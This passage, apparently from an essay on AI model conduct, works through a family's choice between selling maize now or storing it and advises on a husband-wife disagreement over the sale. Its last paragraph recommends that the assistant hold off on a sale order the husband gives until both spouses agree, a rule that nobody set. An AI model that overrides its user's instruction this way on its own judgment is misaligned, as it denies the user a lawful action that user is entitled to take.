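Suppose a bag of grain sells for 30 now and should sell for 45 in six months, and pests will eat a tenth of the stored grain. A stored bag is then worth 40.5 on average, so storing is better than selling now if interest over the six months is below 35 per cent. At 5 per cent a month without compounding, interest is 30 per cent, and storing all ten bags leaves the family 15 better off than selling them now. At 8 per cent a month, selling now leaves them 39 better off than storing.

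The calculation does not settle everything. The wife may want to keep grain in the house because prices could rise far above 45, or because her husband could spend the cash on something other than the loan. He may fear that the lender will take a cow. The assistant should mention these risks whoever is asking. It should also say how many months of meals the ten bags would provide, because the younger children will eat the maize too and cannot ask about it themselves.

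The assistant can also look for a plan that gives both spouses most of what they want. If the lender needs only 90 this month, the family can sell three bags and keep seven. The assistant can suggest this without mentioning the wife's note, because the suggestion follows from the size of the payment. It should label the advice as a household matter and offer a short summary that the couple can listen to together. The summary should be optional, because a wife who is afraid of her husband may have good reason not to raise the subject.

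If the reply is "Sell them all" and the assistant can place the order, it should check whether the couple have agreed who decides about maize sales. If they haven't, it should wait for both of them. Waiting favours the wife for now, but the family can still sell stored maize next week, whereas it may have to pay far more to buy back what it has sold. The assistant cannot prevent the husband from carrying the bags to market himself, but it will not have disclosed his wife's plan or made the sale for him.
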